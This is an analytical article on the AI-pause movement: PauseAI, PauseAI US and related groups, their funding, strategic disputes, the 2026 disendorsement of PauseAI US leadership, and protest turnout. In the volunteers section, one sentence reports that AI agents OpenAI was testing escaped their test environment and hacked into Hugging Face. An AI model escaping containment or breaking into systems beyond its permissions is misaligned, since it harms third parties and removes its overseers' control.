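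"Deceptive" seems too strong for an error that Elmore corrected before the protest, especially since the policy change was itself a reason to demonstrate. But people decide whether to attend a protest partly based on its description, and a group that accuses companies of breaking their promises has to be precise about what those companies promised. Samin's remedy would have been hard to apply because effective altruism has no body that can authorise or forbid a protest. Its main influence over PauseAI US was therefore through donors.

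Samin did not object to addressing the public. He later ran a small fund that planned to buy advertisements to test which explanations of extinction risk work best. In his 2024 review, Dickens ranked Samin's fund first and PauseAI US second.

### What if the companies stop listening?

Scott Alexander had set out the case for good relations with the companies in 2022, and he gave a more detailed version in a comment on Dickens's review. He suspected that the outcome would depend on how much work the big companies put into alignment once AI systems were speeding up AI research. He imagined OpenAI executives deciding whether to give 10 or 20 per cent of their best systems' time to alignment. They might give generously if people they admired cared about it, and much less if they associated it with a "hated socialist decel outgroup" ("decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology down).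 He thought that five new safety laws might not make up for losing the executives' goodwill.

He still leaned towards supporting the kinds of activism that achieve the most for the goodwill they use up. He was most hopeful about preparing a pause campaign for later, when it would be obvious to everyone that something strange was happening.

Dickens thought this depended on several strong assumptions: that alignment is basically easy, that the acceleration will be slow enough for meetings to matter, and that executives are open to persuasion. Alexander did not quite accept the first. He thought the question was whether thousands of copies of an advanced AI would make more progress on alignment than a human genius working with today's systems. He accepted the second, which he took to mean about a year of rapid progress, and thought the third was trivially true, since the companies already have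 alignment teams and presumably argue about their budgets.

The review had also argued that good regulation costs companies money, so any law that companies are happy with is probably too weak. Dickens mostly used OpenAI as evidence that influence from inside fails. The company promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment research, but the heads of the alignment team complained that they never received it, and OpenAI later disbanded the team. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and obtained a seat on its board. The board dismissed Altman, but he returned, and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats.

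Alexander replied that Dickens had counted only the failures, and that people have also done a great deal of good by gaining power within a system. His examples were Abraham Lincoln, who ended slavery, and Jimmy Carter, who he said had pretended to be a racist to become governor of Georgia and then ended segregation there. These examples don't apply easily to AI companies. An elected politician has legal powers that opponents cannot simply ignore, whereas OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out.

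Dickens told Alexander that he had changed his mind "toward greater uncertainty". Although he supported PauseAI US, he said he did not expect pause protests to work and was trying to pick the least bad of several bad plans.

In late 2025 Elmore told effective altruists that they could not threaten to withdraw support they had never given. She complained that they had stayed away from her protests and then cited the low attendance as a reason to dismiss the idea. A former OpenAI employee had earlier agreed with her that the companies had made it "cool to race forward", and that this affected even people who thought they were immune. But several forum members, including some who supported grassroots work, warned that her attacks on effective altruists in general were driving sympathisers away. Another thought her tone would attract people who were tired of the community's manners, though neither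 side had figures.

### Could somebody take over a mass movement?

The old norm of working quietly rested partly on a fear that popular campaigning would become partisan. By 2026 this had grown into a broader objection, that a large movement might end up serving somebody else's purposes. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes of PauseAI discussed it in the comments on the group's 2026 appeal for funds, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. A LessWrong member relayed the objection from a private chat group without endorsing it. It held that campaigners would build up political will they could not control, and that better-organised interests would capture it. The resulting rules might entrench the leading AI companies, or stop American research and leave the field to China. The precedent given was the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American agency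 created to regulate railways, which critics say the railways came to control.

Some replies pointed out that this was an argument against all regulation, not just regulation demanded by a popular movement. The person who had relayed the objection answered that the danger might be greater with a popular movement, because advocates who negotiate privately keep more control over what they have started. That may be true, but companies can send more and better-paid people to private meetings than to a street protest, so private negotiation could also make capture easier.

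PauseAI accepted that the danger was real and said it had to show its approach would do more good than harm. It argued that a movement is easiest to capture when its supporters are a loosely organised crowd that occasionally takes small actions. It wanted members to understand one clear demand and notice if anyone changed it. It also wanted to train them to expect manipulation, and to use language that works for people across the political mainstream. These precautions may protect the organisation, but they give it little control over legislators. A government under public pressure could pass a weak law, call it a pause and expect most voters to lose interest.

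Drift caused by a movement's own members is easier to observe. An organiser of PauseAI Australia estimated in the same discussion that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. When these members raise subjects such as data centres, the organisers try to stick to facts and bring the conversation back to extinction. Another commenter welcomed this because they had seen something quite different from PauseAI in Britain.

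The critic who had compared PauseAI with the climate movement expected a broad coalition to do harm, because artists, environmentalists and opponents of technology want different laws. Their compromise might restrict image generators, which have little to do with extinction, or burden independent researchers so heavily that only the largest companies could continue. After its London march in February 2026, PauseAI reported that people who had come because of AI's present harms came to demand a pause of their own accord at the closing assembly. This is some evidence against the critic's view, but the assembly followed hours of marching behind placards about a pause, so it is a weak test of what coalition members would want from a real negotiation.

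### Who paid for the campaigns?

PauseAI spent less than $600,000 between 2023 and mid-2026, while working in more than fifteen countries. It warned in its appeal that its money would run out in October 2026. It needed $300,000 a year to keep its executive team and hold two training conferences. With about $1 million a year it could complete the team, support new chapters and expand in Asia, and with $3.5 million it could also run paid campaigns. Fournes was more than 80 per cent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement within two years. A reader asked whether volunteers and chapter organisers knew that the central organisation they relied on might not exist in six months.

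The British chapter, which had persuaded dozens of parliamentarians to criticise Google, was already short of money and could not count on paying its staff through the year. Miller put its costs at about £100,000 a year, all of which PauseAI had paid until then. Under the new federation, national chapters had to raise their own money, and PauseAI could support the British one only until the end of June 2026. A commenter on Miller's post *One year of PauseAI UK* calculated that he might have a month to find £25,000 and thought he had rather buried this news. In a separate appeal on the fundraising website Manifund, PauseAI UK said it had enough money for about three months at its minimum level of spending.

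PauseAI US was better off, with three employees and a projected budget of about $440,000 a year. Elmore hoped to raise $1 million in 2026 to hire more people. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a recommended grant of $200,000, nearly half of that budget, to raise public awareness. The grant summary includes the message "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe", which is close to PauseAI's demand.

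The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large AI safety funder, had given PauseAI US several preliminary "speculation grants". But Elmore (2024), in *AMA PauseAI US needs money*, reported that the group had unexpectedly received nothing in the fund's main round. A refusal from this fund may be weak evidence of what its advisers think of protest. Zvi (2025), who advised the fund in 2024 and 2025, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had no time to investigate every promising application seriously and had to rely on rules of thumb. In 2025 there were also more good applicants than the fund could support. Still, rules of thumb tend to favour familiar kinds of organisation, and few AI safety charities had resembled PauseAI US.

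Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) turned Elmore down in 2023. She called its reasons nonsensical and accused it of serving Anthropic's interests, but she did not say what the reasons were. Dickens, who has no inside knowledge, thought Open Philanthropy preferred organisations that behave respectably and play down the risk of extinction, and did not want to fund anyone who worked against AI companies. He avoided giving to anything it had funded.

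A financial link makes the suspicion understandable. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next large wave of safety money depends on AI companies going public. A funder in that position has more to give if the companies do well. This conflict of interest does not show that any particular grant was decided by it, and Shulman's argument about timing would have been reason enough to refuse.

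Coefficient Giving supports technical research on a much larger scale. According to Stan, the non-profit Redwood Research is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Another research organisation, FAR.AI, obtained commitments of over $30 million in a single year, partly from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

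| Organisation | Sum | What the sum is |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Under $600,000 | Total budget from 2023 to mid-2026 |
| PauseAI US | About $440,000 | Projected budget for one year |
| PauseAI UK | About £100,000 | Yearly cost |
| Redwood Research | $36 million | One grant |
| FAR.AI | Over $30 million | Commitments secured in 2025 |

Redwood's one grant is about sixty times what PauseAI had in its first three years. The sums are not strictly comparable, because grants and commitments may cover several years and technical research needs expensive staff and computers.

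### Why did Dickens donate?

The imbalance was one of Dickens's main reasons for giving. He argued that almost none of the money in AI goes to safety, and almost none of the safety money goes to public advocacy, so another dollar should achieve more there. He also argued that institutional funders especially dislike protests, which makes protests a better opportunity for individual donors. He planned to give $30,000 to PauseAI US and $5,000 to Samin's fund, and had already given $5,000 to PauseAI. He preferred the American group mainly because most of the leading AI companies are in the United States. If public campaigning and direct lobbying had been equally well funded, he would have favoured lobbying.

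Dickens also built a rough model to compare policy work with alignment research. He likened a donation to a vote, which changes the result only if the other votes are tied. In his model, money for alignment research matters only if total spending ends up close to what the problem costs to solve. His median guesses were that solving it would cost $100 billion and that people would spend $1 billion. He was so unsure of both figures that their ranges overlapped, so a donation still had some chance of making the difference. On these assumptions, policy work was about three times as cost-effective as alignment research.

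Somewhat more pessimistic assumptions raised that ratio above 1,000, but research became the better choice if alignment had close to an even chance of being solved without government intervention. Dickens called the numbers made up and said he had decided to fund policy before he built the model. The model is useful mainly for showing where he and the large funders might disagree. Someone who expects researchers to solve alignment in time may see no reason to correct the shortage of money for protest.

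He also considered funding Stop AI but decided against it. Its demand seemed excessive to him and its public arguments weak, and he noticed that its founders changed their explanation during an interview. They said they had blocked OpenAI's entrance to hinder its staff, but when the interviewer asked why they had also blocked traffic, they said it was to raise awareness.

### Positions by late 2026

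Some established organisations had moved closer to the protesters. MIRI now argued openly for shutting down frontier AI development, and the Center for AI Safety had briefly employed the podcast host John Sherman. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI. Pause AI appears on the same list, alongside respectable organisations that association with protesters might have been expected to scare off, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

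The companies' language had changed too. In 2026, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. That falls well short of asking for a pause, but it makes it harder to argue that AI labs will stop talking to anyone who raises the subject.

The remaining disagreement is largely about timing. Alexander wanted to prepare for a campaign that would begin when AI was visibly accelerating, which fits PauseAI's case for training volunteers before a crisis. People who share his view could support PauseAI as a reserve for that campaign, even if they think its present demand is premature. By PauseAI's own figures, this would cost them $300,000 a year.

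## Why did PauseAI break with PauseAI US?

PauseAI opened its 2026 fundraising post by noting that the post was not about PauseAI US, which had different leaders and a different approach. Within a few months, PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of those leaders. Both organisations wanted the same treaty and tried to get it by having voters talk to their representatives, so the quarrel was not over what to demand.

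### A shared name and separate accounts

Elmore led the first PauseAI protest in the United States in 2023. She also co-signed a forum post with Miller and Meindertsma about an early international protest, according to EA Forum's *PauseAI* page. Her group had no charitable status at first, so Manifund acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving donations on its behalf. This arrangement ended in December 2024, when PauseAI US became a registered American charity, according to Elmore's *AMA* (2024). PauseAI itself is a Dutch foundation, according to Longterm Wiki.

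Each organisation also raised its own money. The Future of Life Institute has supported both separately. PauseAI announced its funding from the institute in 2025 and used it to advertise four paid jobs. PauseAI paid its British chapter's costs, which gave it some control over what the chapter did. It seems to have had no such control over PauseAI US.

Outsiders could hardly have known this. PauseAI's website described it as a network with "national organizations like PauseAI US", each running its own campaigns while PauseAI coordinated globally. A commenter under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, the LessWrong copy of the appeal, told PauseAI that its opening note did not match how the public saw the two groups, and that a good deed by one reflected well on the other; presumably, a bad deed by one also reflected badly on the other.

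### Elmore's case against the safety community

Elmore thinks people who work for AI companies, or make excuses for them, share the blame for the danger. In 2026, she wrote on X, "It's wrong to work for the AI companies and it's wrong to defend them," and added that it was wrong to have friends with a stake in disempowering humanity.

Elmore explained her reasoning in June 2026 to Liron Shapira, a PauseAI US member who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She put the chance of disaster at 50 to 60 per cent and compared AI development to a speeding train with no brakes. She does not trust anyone who is reluctant to stop the train first and decide later whether to restart it. Safety research inside the companies does not reassure her, because the researchers are either employees or depend on the companies for permission to study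 the models. She also does not think a technical solution would be enough, because a machine that can do people great good can also do them great harm, so somebody outside the companies has to govern it.

Scott Alexander had cited Lincoln as an example of someone doing good from within a system. In her forum comments, Elmore drew a different lesson from the history of slavery, arguing that neither abolition nor AI safety should depend on the goodwill of "the guilty parties". On this view, a safety researcher at Anthropic lends respectability to something that ought to stop.

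In an interview on 16 September 2025, Elmore also accused the safety community of caring more about its standing in the technology world than about reducing the risk. Brapodd (2025), a podcast directory, notes in its summary that her protests had strained some of her closest relationships in the field. She told Shapira that when she first became convinced of the danger, she asked why nobody talked to the public about it. People answered that the subject was weird and the community would look bad. This is her best evidence, and it fits other accounts of the field before 2023.

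Elmore's other main example is weaker. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book calling for a halt to developing superintelligence. PauseAI US held launch events in about four American cities without MIRI's help. Elmore was shocked that members of LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky founded, seemed more excited by critiques of the book than by the book, and concluded that for them it "wasn't really about saving the world". Shapira shared her disappointment but reported that the site's team had replied that LessWrong exists to discuss new ideas, and that promoting a book its readers already agreed with was somebody else's job. People can decline to promote a book for that reason and still sincerely fear AI.

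By then Elmore was already leaving effective altruism. In June 2025, in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, she compared herself to a spurned lover who can't believe the love wasn't real. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote that trying to convince effective altruists was no longer worth her time or energy. She expected the movement to split into a wing that supports the AI industry and one that opposes it, and thought meaningful technical safety work would come only after a pause.

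### Naming people

Many people in AI safety could accept most of that, but they objected to Elmore applying it to individuals by name. In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic. He wrote that the technology such companies were building had a significant probability of destroying humanity's future, and he explained at length why he was going anyway. Elmore replied, "Sellout."

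Carlsmith is a good case for her, because he accepts her premise about the danger. Even so, someone in his position may honestly believe that his presence makes a catastrophe less likely. If he is wrong about that, he has made a terrible mistake, but "sellout" implies that he knows better and took the job for the money or the status. As a LessWrong commenter put it, whether a person is a bad actor depends partly on whether he knows that what he is doing is bad. (The commenter added that people can deceive themselves, and that this is blameworthy too.)

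Elmore often criticises people's character as well as their actions. She told Shapira that Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, was "one of the most egocentric and hubristic people ever", a judgment readers have no way to check. Shapira, one of Elmore's friendliest critics, objects to her habit of psychoanalysing people. He thinks many of her moral judgments are well reasoned, but that others are subjective impressions she has not argued for in enough detail to persuade a neutral reader.

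Critics on LessWrong summarised Elmore's defence of this style as four claims: the situation is an emergency, people find polite criticism too easy to ignore, an angry confrontation can be the first step towards changing somebody's mind, and callouts bring in donations and recruits. One critic doubted that this style would make a pause more acceptable to the wider public. He said harsh moral condemnation did not seem to have worked very well in animal advocacy, where Elmore had learnt to campaign. Shapira answered that people rarely allow themselves a thought until they have seen somebody else express it, and said Elmore's example had made it easier for him to judge company employees in public. Similarly, PauseAI US expects to do most of its good by widening the range of acceptable opinion on policy, so that milder safety measures can pass.

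There is some anecdotal evidence that PauseAI US damaged PauseAI's reputation. A British commenter had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they assumed PauseAI endorsed Elmore's approach, and said quite a few people they had spoken to felt the same. Another had disliked PauseAI for perhaps a year because of things the American group did. A third, who works on AI safety, accused Elmore of harassing him and comparing him to a defender of slavery. Someone who had read the exchange replied that Elmore had taken one of his posts at face value, as friendly towards the AI companies, and that they hadn't read it as a joke either. He said that the post was a joke and that the comparison with slavery was still unacceptable.

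The most heated argument was about punishment. In her blog post *Holly's basilisk*, Elmore imagined a disaster bad enough to make the world accept a pause, and asked what would happen to the people responsible. She pointed out that if they pleaded that no law had forbidden building a superintelligence, they would be making much the same defense as the defendants at Nuremberg.

One critic read this as a call for state violence. The critic also thought it would end cooperation with safety researchers inside the companies, whose papers campaigners could otherwise show to politicians. Others objected to punishing people under laws passed after the fact. A defender replied that societies use trials instead of violence, and that existing law, such as the offence of reckless endangerment, might already cover the worst conduct. Asking for a trial is not asking for violence, but the campaign needs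 some of the people now building AI to accept a pause, and they have less reason to do so if they expect to be prosecuted afterwards.

### PauseAI's silence in mid-2026

PauseAI's appeal left all of this out, and readers noticed. One wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that nobody could evaluate PauseAI without understanding what PauseAI US had done, and that a single sentence calling it a distinct entity was far from enough. He also thought PauseAI's history was incomplete without an account of how the two groups had developed together, and he recommended more candour from an organisation asking for money.

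A PauseAI staff member answered that there had been a lot to cover and that the organisation wanted to be thoughtful about how it represented others. The reader said this sounded like customer service, and like a promise never to answer. The staff member then explained that the parallel history was not central to the post, and that describing it there would have blurred a distinction people already found confusing. They added that PauseAI intended to say more but wanted to be accurate, and that they themselves had joined only a few months earlier and did not know the history well. They asked for a few days. The reader said he hardly expected a real answer.

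The question was fair, because PauseAI's website presented PauseAI US as part of its network. If PauseAI was already considering a break, its caution was also reasonable, but its donors were meanwhile making decisions without information that PauseAI knew was important.

### The withdrawal of endorsement

Fournes explained the break in an email to supporters, probably sent in the first days of September 2026. In it, PauseAI announced that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". A recipient posted the email on LessWrong, where people were debating it by about 4 September.

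PauseAI broke with PauseAI US mainly because it opposes attacks on people's character. It was willing to point out harmful actions, but it condemned personal attacks, which it considered incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence, in principle and in their results. It said the movement would not win by vilifying people it was trying to bring to the table, or grow by relying on "personal drama and shaming". It also believed that the AI safety community was beginning to change its mind and would support a pause if somebody showed that one was workable, so it wanted to make it easy for people to change their position.

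After the attack on Sam Altman's home in April, PauseAI had already called for respectful dialogue and asked its members to act in good faith. But even people who disliked Elmore's methods objected to the claim that criticising character conflicts with nonviolence. Several said that people judge character to decide whom to trust, and that actions are the best evidence of character. If a company's chief executive has repeatedly broken promises, the public needs to know that he may break the next one.

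Another commenter suggested a more careful version of the rule, in which an organisation sticks to observations, such as the failure of OpenAI's board to remove Altman. Individual members could still say for themselves that they do not trust him. This is sensible, since an organisation cannot know what all its members think of somebody and its supporters tend to repeat what it says. It would still leave hard cases, such as the "reckless" chants debated in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, because "reckless" is a judgement of both an executive's conduct and character.

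In practice the withdrawal changed little, because the organisations already had separate legal status, staff and budgets. But PauseAI invited US supporters to keep working with it, so American volunteers now had to choose between two groups with nearly the same name. The recipient who posted the email found this very confusing. PauseAI also referred only to the "current" leadership of PauseAI US, which left room for reconciliation under new leaders.

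PauseAI US kept its name. It had used the name long before PauseAI's federation and licences existed, and PauseAI disowned the group's leaders but did not stop them from using it. Some commenters expected PauseAI to change its own name. One thought this would reward PauseAI US for behaviour that PauseAI considered bad. Yudkowsky wrote that in PauseAI's position he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably rename the organisation to do it, though he did not endorse all of PauseAI's reasons. He was not a neutral observer, since Elmore had been attacking him in public.

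PauseAI US does not appear to have published a formal reply. When Elmore returned to Doom Debates in October 2026 for *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, she corrected Shapira at the start for calling her group PauseAI. She said its full name was PauseAI US and that there were other PauseAIs in other countries. The episode's notes link to a post she wrote about infighting, with a title adapted from a Monty Python joke about rival factions to mean that such groups should not simply get along. In June, she had told Shapira that conflicts between people who agree on almost everything are in some ways the most real.

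PauseAI's complaint about Elmore was much like her own complaint about Yudkowsky. In the October interview, she said that he alienated people and damaged the cause's reputation, and that a photograph he had taken had made it harder for her to work on AI safety in public.

### Conduct, strategy or the name?

PauseAI said it broke with PauseAI US over Elmore's conduct. The public record partly supports this, since Elmore plainly does what PauseAI objected to and defends doing it. But only PauseAI has given an account of the two organisations' private dealings, and one reader remarked that the email contained hardly any of Elmore's own words. The public record doesn't show whether PauseAI warned her first or asked her to give up the name.

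A disagreement about strategy underlay the one about manners. PauseAI expects the safety community to change its mind and wants its support. Elmore has given up on most of that community and would rather put pressure on it or appeal directly to Congress. She moved from San Francisco to Washington in 2026 to do so. Insulting safety researchers therefore does far more harm to PauseAI's strategy than to hers. Two groups with different names could have continued to disagree for years, but because these two shared a name, PauseAI suffered the consequences of a strategy it had not chosen.

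A shortage of money may have made the matter urgent. PauseAI had expected to run out in October, although Fournes reported over the summer that a new donation should last two more months. He also wrote that a good reputation was very important to PauseAI, and that people like Yoshua Bengio deliberately kept some distance from its advocacy. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) describes grassroots groups in general as badly underfunded and warns that scarcity can distort how they act. A LessWrong commenter suspected that PauseAI was trying to placate large funders whom PauseAI US had angered.

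The commenter's own evidence only partly supports this. The commenter says the Survival and Flourishing Fund refused to fund PauseAI because it no longer funded any advocacy or anything that resembled a call for violence, which it defined broadly enough to include jokes by fictional characters. If the fund rejects all advocacy, disowning Elmore would not have brought its money back, though it might have reassured other donors.

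## How much have the groups grown, and who takes part?

By the time PauseAI broke with PauseAI US in September 2026, newer groups were organising some of the largest AI protests. Turnout is the most widely reported sign of growth, but nearly all the figures are rough estimates by organisers or journalists.

PauseAI UK began with two people. Alistair Stewart organised the first protest, outside Google DeepMind in 2023, and only Miller, the group's director, joined him, as Miller recalled in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). About 20 people came to the London protest in May 2024, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). A protest in the summer of 2025, presumably the mock trial outside Google DeepMind, drew a few dozen.

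Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* estimates that about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google on 28 February 2026. Pull the Plug, a new group that helped run the march, put the day's total at 500, including an assembly afterwards. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer who had marched wrote of "thousands". This is hard to believe, because PauseAI had an incentive to report a big crowd and claimed only "more than 300".

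Stop the AI Race, led by Michaël Trazzi, one of the hunger strikers of 2025, organised a march in San Francisco in July 2026. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, put turnout at over 200. *San Francisco*, from the small German political site rf-news, put it at about 350 and called the march the largest demonstration against AI development in American history.

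On 20 October 2026, a new non-profit called Irreplaceable held a nationwide walkout to demand a freeze on AI. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported about two dozen protesters in San Francisco. A month later, PauseAI UK marched to Downing Street. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported hundreds of protesters. A correspondent for the Russian state news agency TASS estimated about 1,000, according to Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ*.

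| Date | Place | Organiser | Turnout | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | Brussels | PauseAI | 7 | Meindertsma, its founder |
| 2023 | London | PauseAI UK | 2 | Miller, one of the two |
| 13 May 2024 | London | PauseAI | About 20 | ReadWrite |
| Summer 2025 | London | PauseAI UK | A few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | About 300 at the peak; 500 over the day | Transformer; Pull the Plug |
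| March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About 200 | Unclear |
| July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race and others | Over 200; about 350 | San Francisco Chronicle; rf-news |
| 20 October 2026 | About 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable and partners | About two dozen in San Francisco; no national total | KQED |
| 21 November 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | Hundreds; about 1,000 | Anews; TASS |

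The Campaign for AI Safety newsletter publicised PauseAI's international protests of 21 October 2023 and its protest at Bletchley Park on 1 November, but gave no attendance figures. The protests must have been small, because Meindertsma said a few months later that no protest had drawn more than about 20 people.

The walkout is the hardest event to measure. UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, relaying France 24, reported that it took place in more than 50 cities, whereas KQED's count of 50 included college campuses. If every site had drawn as many people as San Francisco, about 1,200 people would have taken part nationally. But San Francisco may well have been atypical, since much of the walkout took place at universities.

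### From 20 marchers to 300

Turnout in London rose from about 20 in May 2024 to about 300 in February 2026, doubling roughly every five and a half months. PauseAI UK claims in *One year of PauseAI UK* that its protests double in size every seven months. At that rate, only about 170 people would have marched in February.

But PauseAI organised the first protest by itself, while the second was a joint march with other groups. PauseAI called it the first coalition march of AI activist groups and said it expected a record turnout for that reason. Pull the Plug, Assemble and Mad Youth Organise took part, and Global Action Plan, which was coordinating protests against data centres across Britain that weekend, gave its support. Many of these groups' supporters had complaints that PauseAI does not campaign on, and some would presumably have stayed at home if PauseAI had marched alone.

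The timing of the growth also suggests that the partners mattered. While PauseAI was protesting on its own, turnout went from about 20 in May 2024 to a few dozen in the summer of 2025. If a few dozen means 40, turnout took more than a year to double, even though PauseAI's training conference had brought volunteers to London just before the mock trial. It then grew more than sevenfold in eight months, to 300. Nobody recorded how many marchers came through each group. If half came because of the partners, PauseAI's own turnout still grew seven- or eightfold from May 2024, which would fit its claim of doubling every seven months.

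The November march is a better comparison with 2024, because PauseAI UK organised it and the placards that Anews described were about extinction and artificial general intelligence. PauseAI's turnout in London had doubled roughly every eight months since May 2024 if "hundreds" means about 300, or about every five and a half months if the TASS correspondent was right. Both rates are fast, but the 2024 crowd was so small that ten more people would have changed them noticeably. The November march also followed several months of alarming news about AI, so it may be a poor guide to how PauseAI grows in a quiet year.

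PauseAI UK has described a scenario in which the doubling continues until a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister has to open negotiations for a pause. A reader of its post objected that doubling every seven months would only turn 300 marchers into 600 by October 2026, and wondered how many there would be by February 2029, when some forecasters expect AI to outperform the best human experts. At that rate, there would be about 10,600 marchers in February 2029 and a million in late 2032.

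The same reader applied the rate to volunteers. If PauseAI UK had between five and ten people giving it more than five hours a week, it would need about six years to reach 10,000 such volunteers. PauseAI hopes to grow faster largely through a sudden event that brings in far more people than its normal recruitment does.

### Volunteers and members

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PauseAI organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week. Miller told Foot that the group had grown fairly steadily for three years, and then everything had "completely changed" within a week.

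The best figures for the surge come from a Guardian report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva as *Pull the plug*. Volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack, and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. The earlier rate must therefore have been about 50 a week, which is consistent with PauseAI's mid-2026 statement that around 200 people applied to volunteer every month. The 681 sign-ups were nearly 14 times that weekly rate.

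Foot's figure was much larger. He wrote that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign in a few days. He did not say what they had signed up to, but it was probably a petition or a mailing list, since PauseAI counted volunteers in the hundreds. Even the smaller number measures interest more than activity. PauseAI had said before the surge that newcomers were arriving faster than it could take them in, and it is too early to know how many of the September recruits will still be active in a year. But Fournes said many existing volunteers had decided to give far more of their time.

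Most other measures of PauseAI's size also come from PauseAI itself. In mid-2026 it reported more than fifteen national groups, and the Guardian counted 17 countries in early October. The French chapter had more than a hundred paying members and its own paid staff, and had started ten local groups since the previous December. A hundred members is very few for a country of nearly 70 million, but paying a subscription shows more commitment than joining a Discord server.

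These figures cannot show how fast PauseAI's active membership has grown, because PauseAI had no participation figures before its first email campaign in February 2026. Only protest turnout can be compared between 2024 and 2026, and it depends heavily on who else is marching.

### The newer groups

Pull the Plug was the most important partner in February. Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up in Britain at the end of 2025. By October 2026 it had about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40. The organisers said it had an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry.

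Pull the Plug wants the British government to pay for citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. A citizens' assembly works much like a jury: ordinary people hear from experts and then decide. The group says it is not against AI and will convene an assembly itself if the government refuses. Unlike PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, Pull the Plug mainly wants to change who decides. An assembly might choose a pause, compensation for artists, limits on data centres, or very little. Lurken told Transformer that campaigners did not have to choose between present harms and future risks.

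Pull the Plug scheduled another march for 5 December 2026, two weeks after PauseAI UK's. Most of the group's published complaints are about present harms. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, it objects to misinformation, surveillance, the theft of copyrighted work and damage to the environment, and invites people to join climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs. The page mentions neither extinction nor a pause. Not all members share that emphasis. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender whom the Guardian interviewed, joined after reading about the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation.

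Pull the Plug also uses methods that PauseAI avoids. In late September or early October 2026, Emma filmed while two other members unfurled a banner at a technology industry dinner in a London hotel, where an Nvidia executive was due to speak. Staff or guests wrestled the activists out of the room. The month before, another member climbed onto a chair at an AI conference and told the audience that the people in charge of the technology were at best incompetent. Her speech received 153,000 likes on Instagram, about 500 times the group's membership.

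Stop the AI Race, Trazzi's group, is much closer to PauseAI. It wants an international agreement that includes China to temporarily stop the training of larger and more capable models, while existing systems stay in use. It suggests that researchers now making AI more capable should work on narrower applications and alignment instead. At the July march, its protesters addressed the demand to the companies' chief executives, as PauseAI had in February.

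According to rf-news, the coalition behind the July march included PauseAI, Stop AI, David Krueger's organisation Evitable and several other groups. If that is correct, supporters of PauseAI, which is strictly law-abiding, marched alongside supporters of Stop AI, which is known for chaining doors shut. However, rf-news did not specify which PauseAI it meant, and PauseAI US says that it has never worked with Stop AI. Police closed streets for the march, and there were no confrontations, unlike at some of Stop AI's earlier protests at OpenAI.

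Irreplaceable, the organiser of the October walkout, has different political roots. KQED reports that several climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions founded it in August 2026. It aims to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and bring about federal legislation. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United, Public Citizen and Food & Water Watch. Evitable and Stop the AI Race are also on the list, but PauseAI and PauseAI US are not.

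Irreplaceable uses the argument about extinction. Its page quotes Coxon, researchers who still work at Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies' chief executives on the danger or on the need to slow down. The group also accuses the companies of stealing people's work, destroying jobs, wrecking the climate and spying on communities. It models its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement, which the group says brought a million people to Central Park in June 1982.

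The freeze sought by the walkout's organisers would end under different conditions from PauseAI's pause. PauseAI would lift its pause when somebody could show that the new systems were safe and under democratic control. The walkout's organisers wanted development to stop until regulations gave the public a say in how AI is used. Congress could in principle pass such regulations without solving any technical problem. The organisers also appealed mainly to American legislators, while PauseAI wants a treaty.

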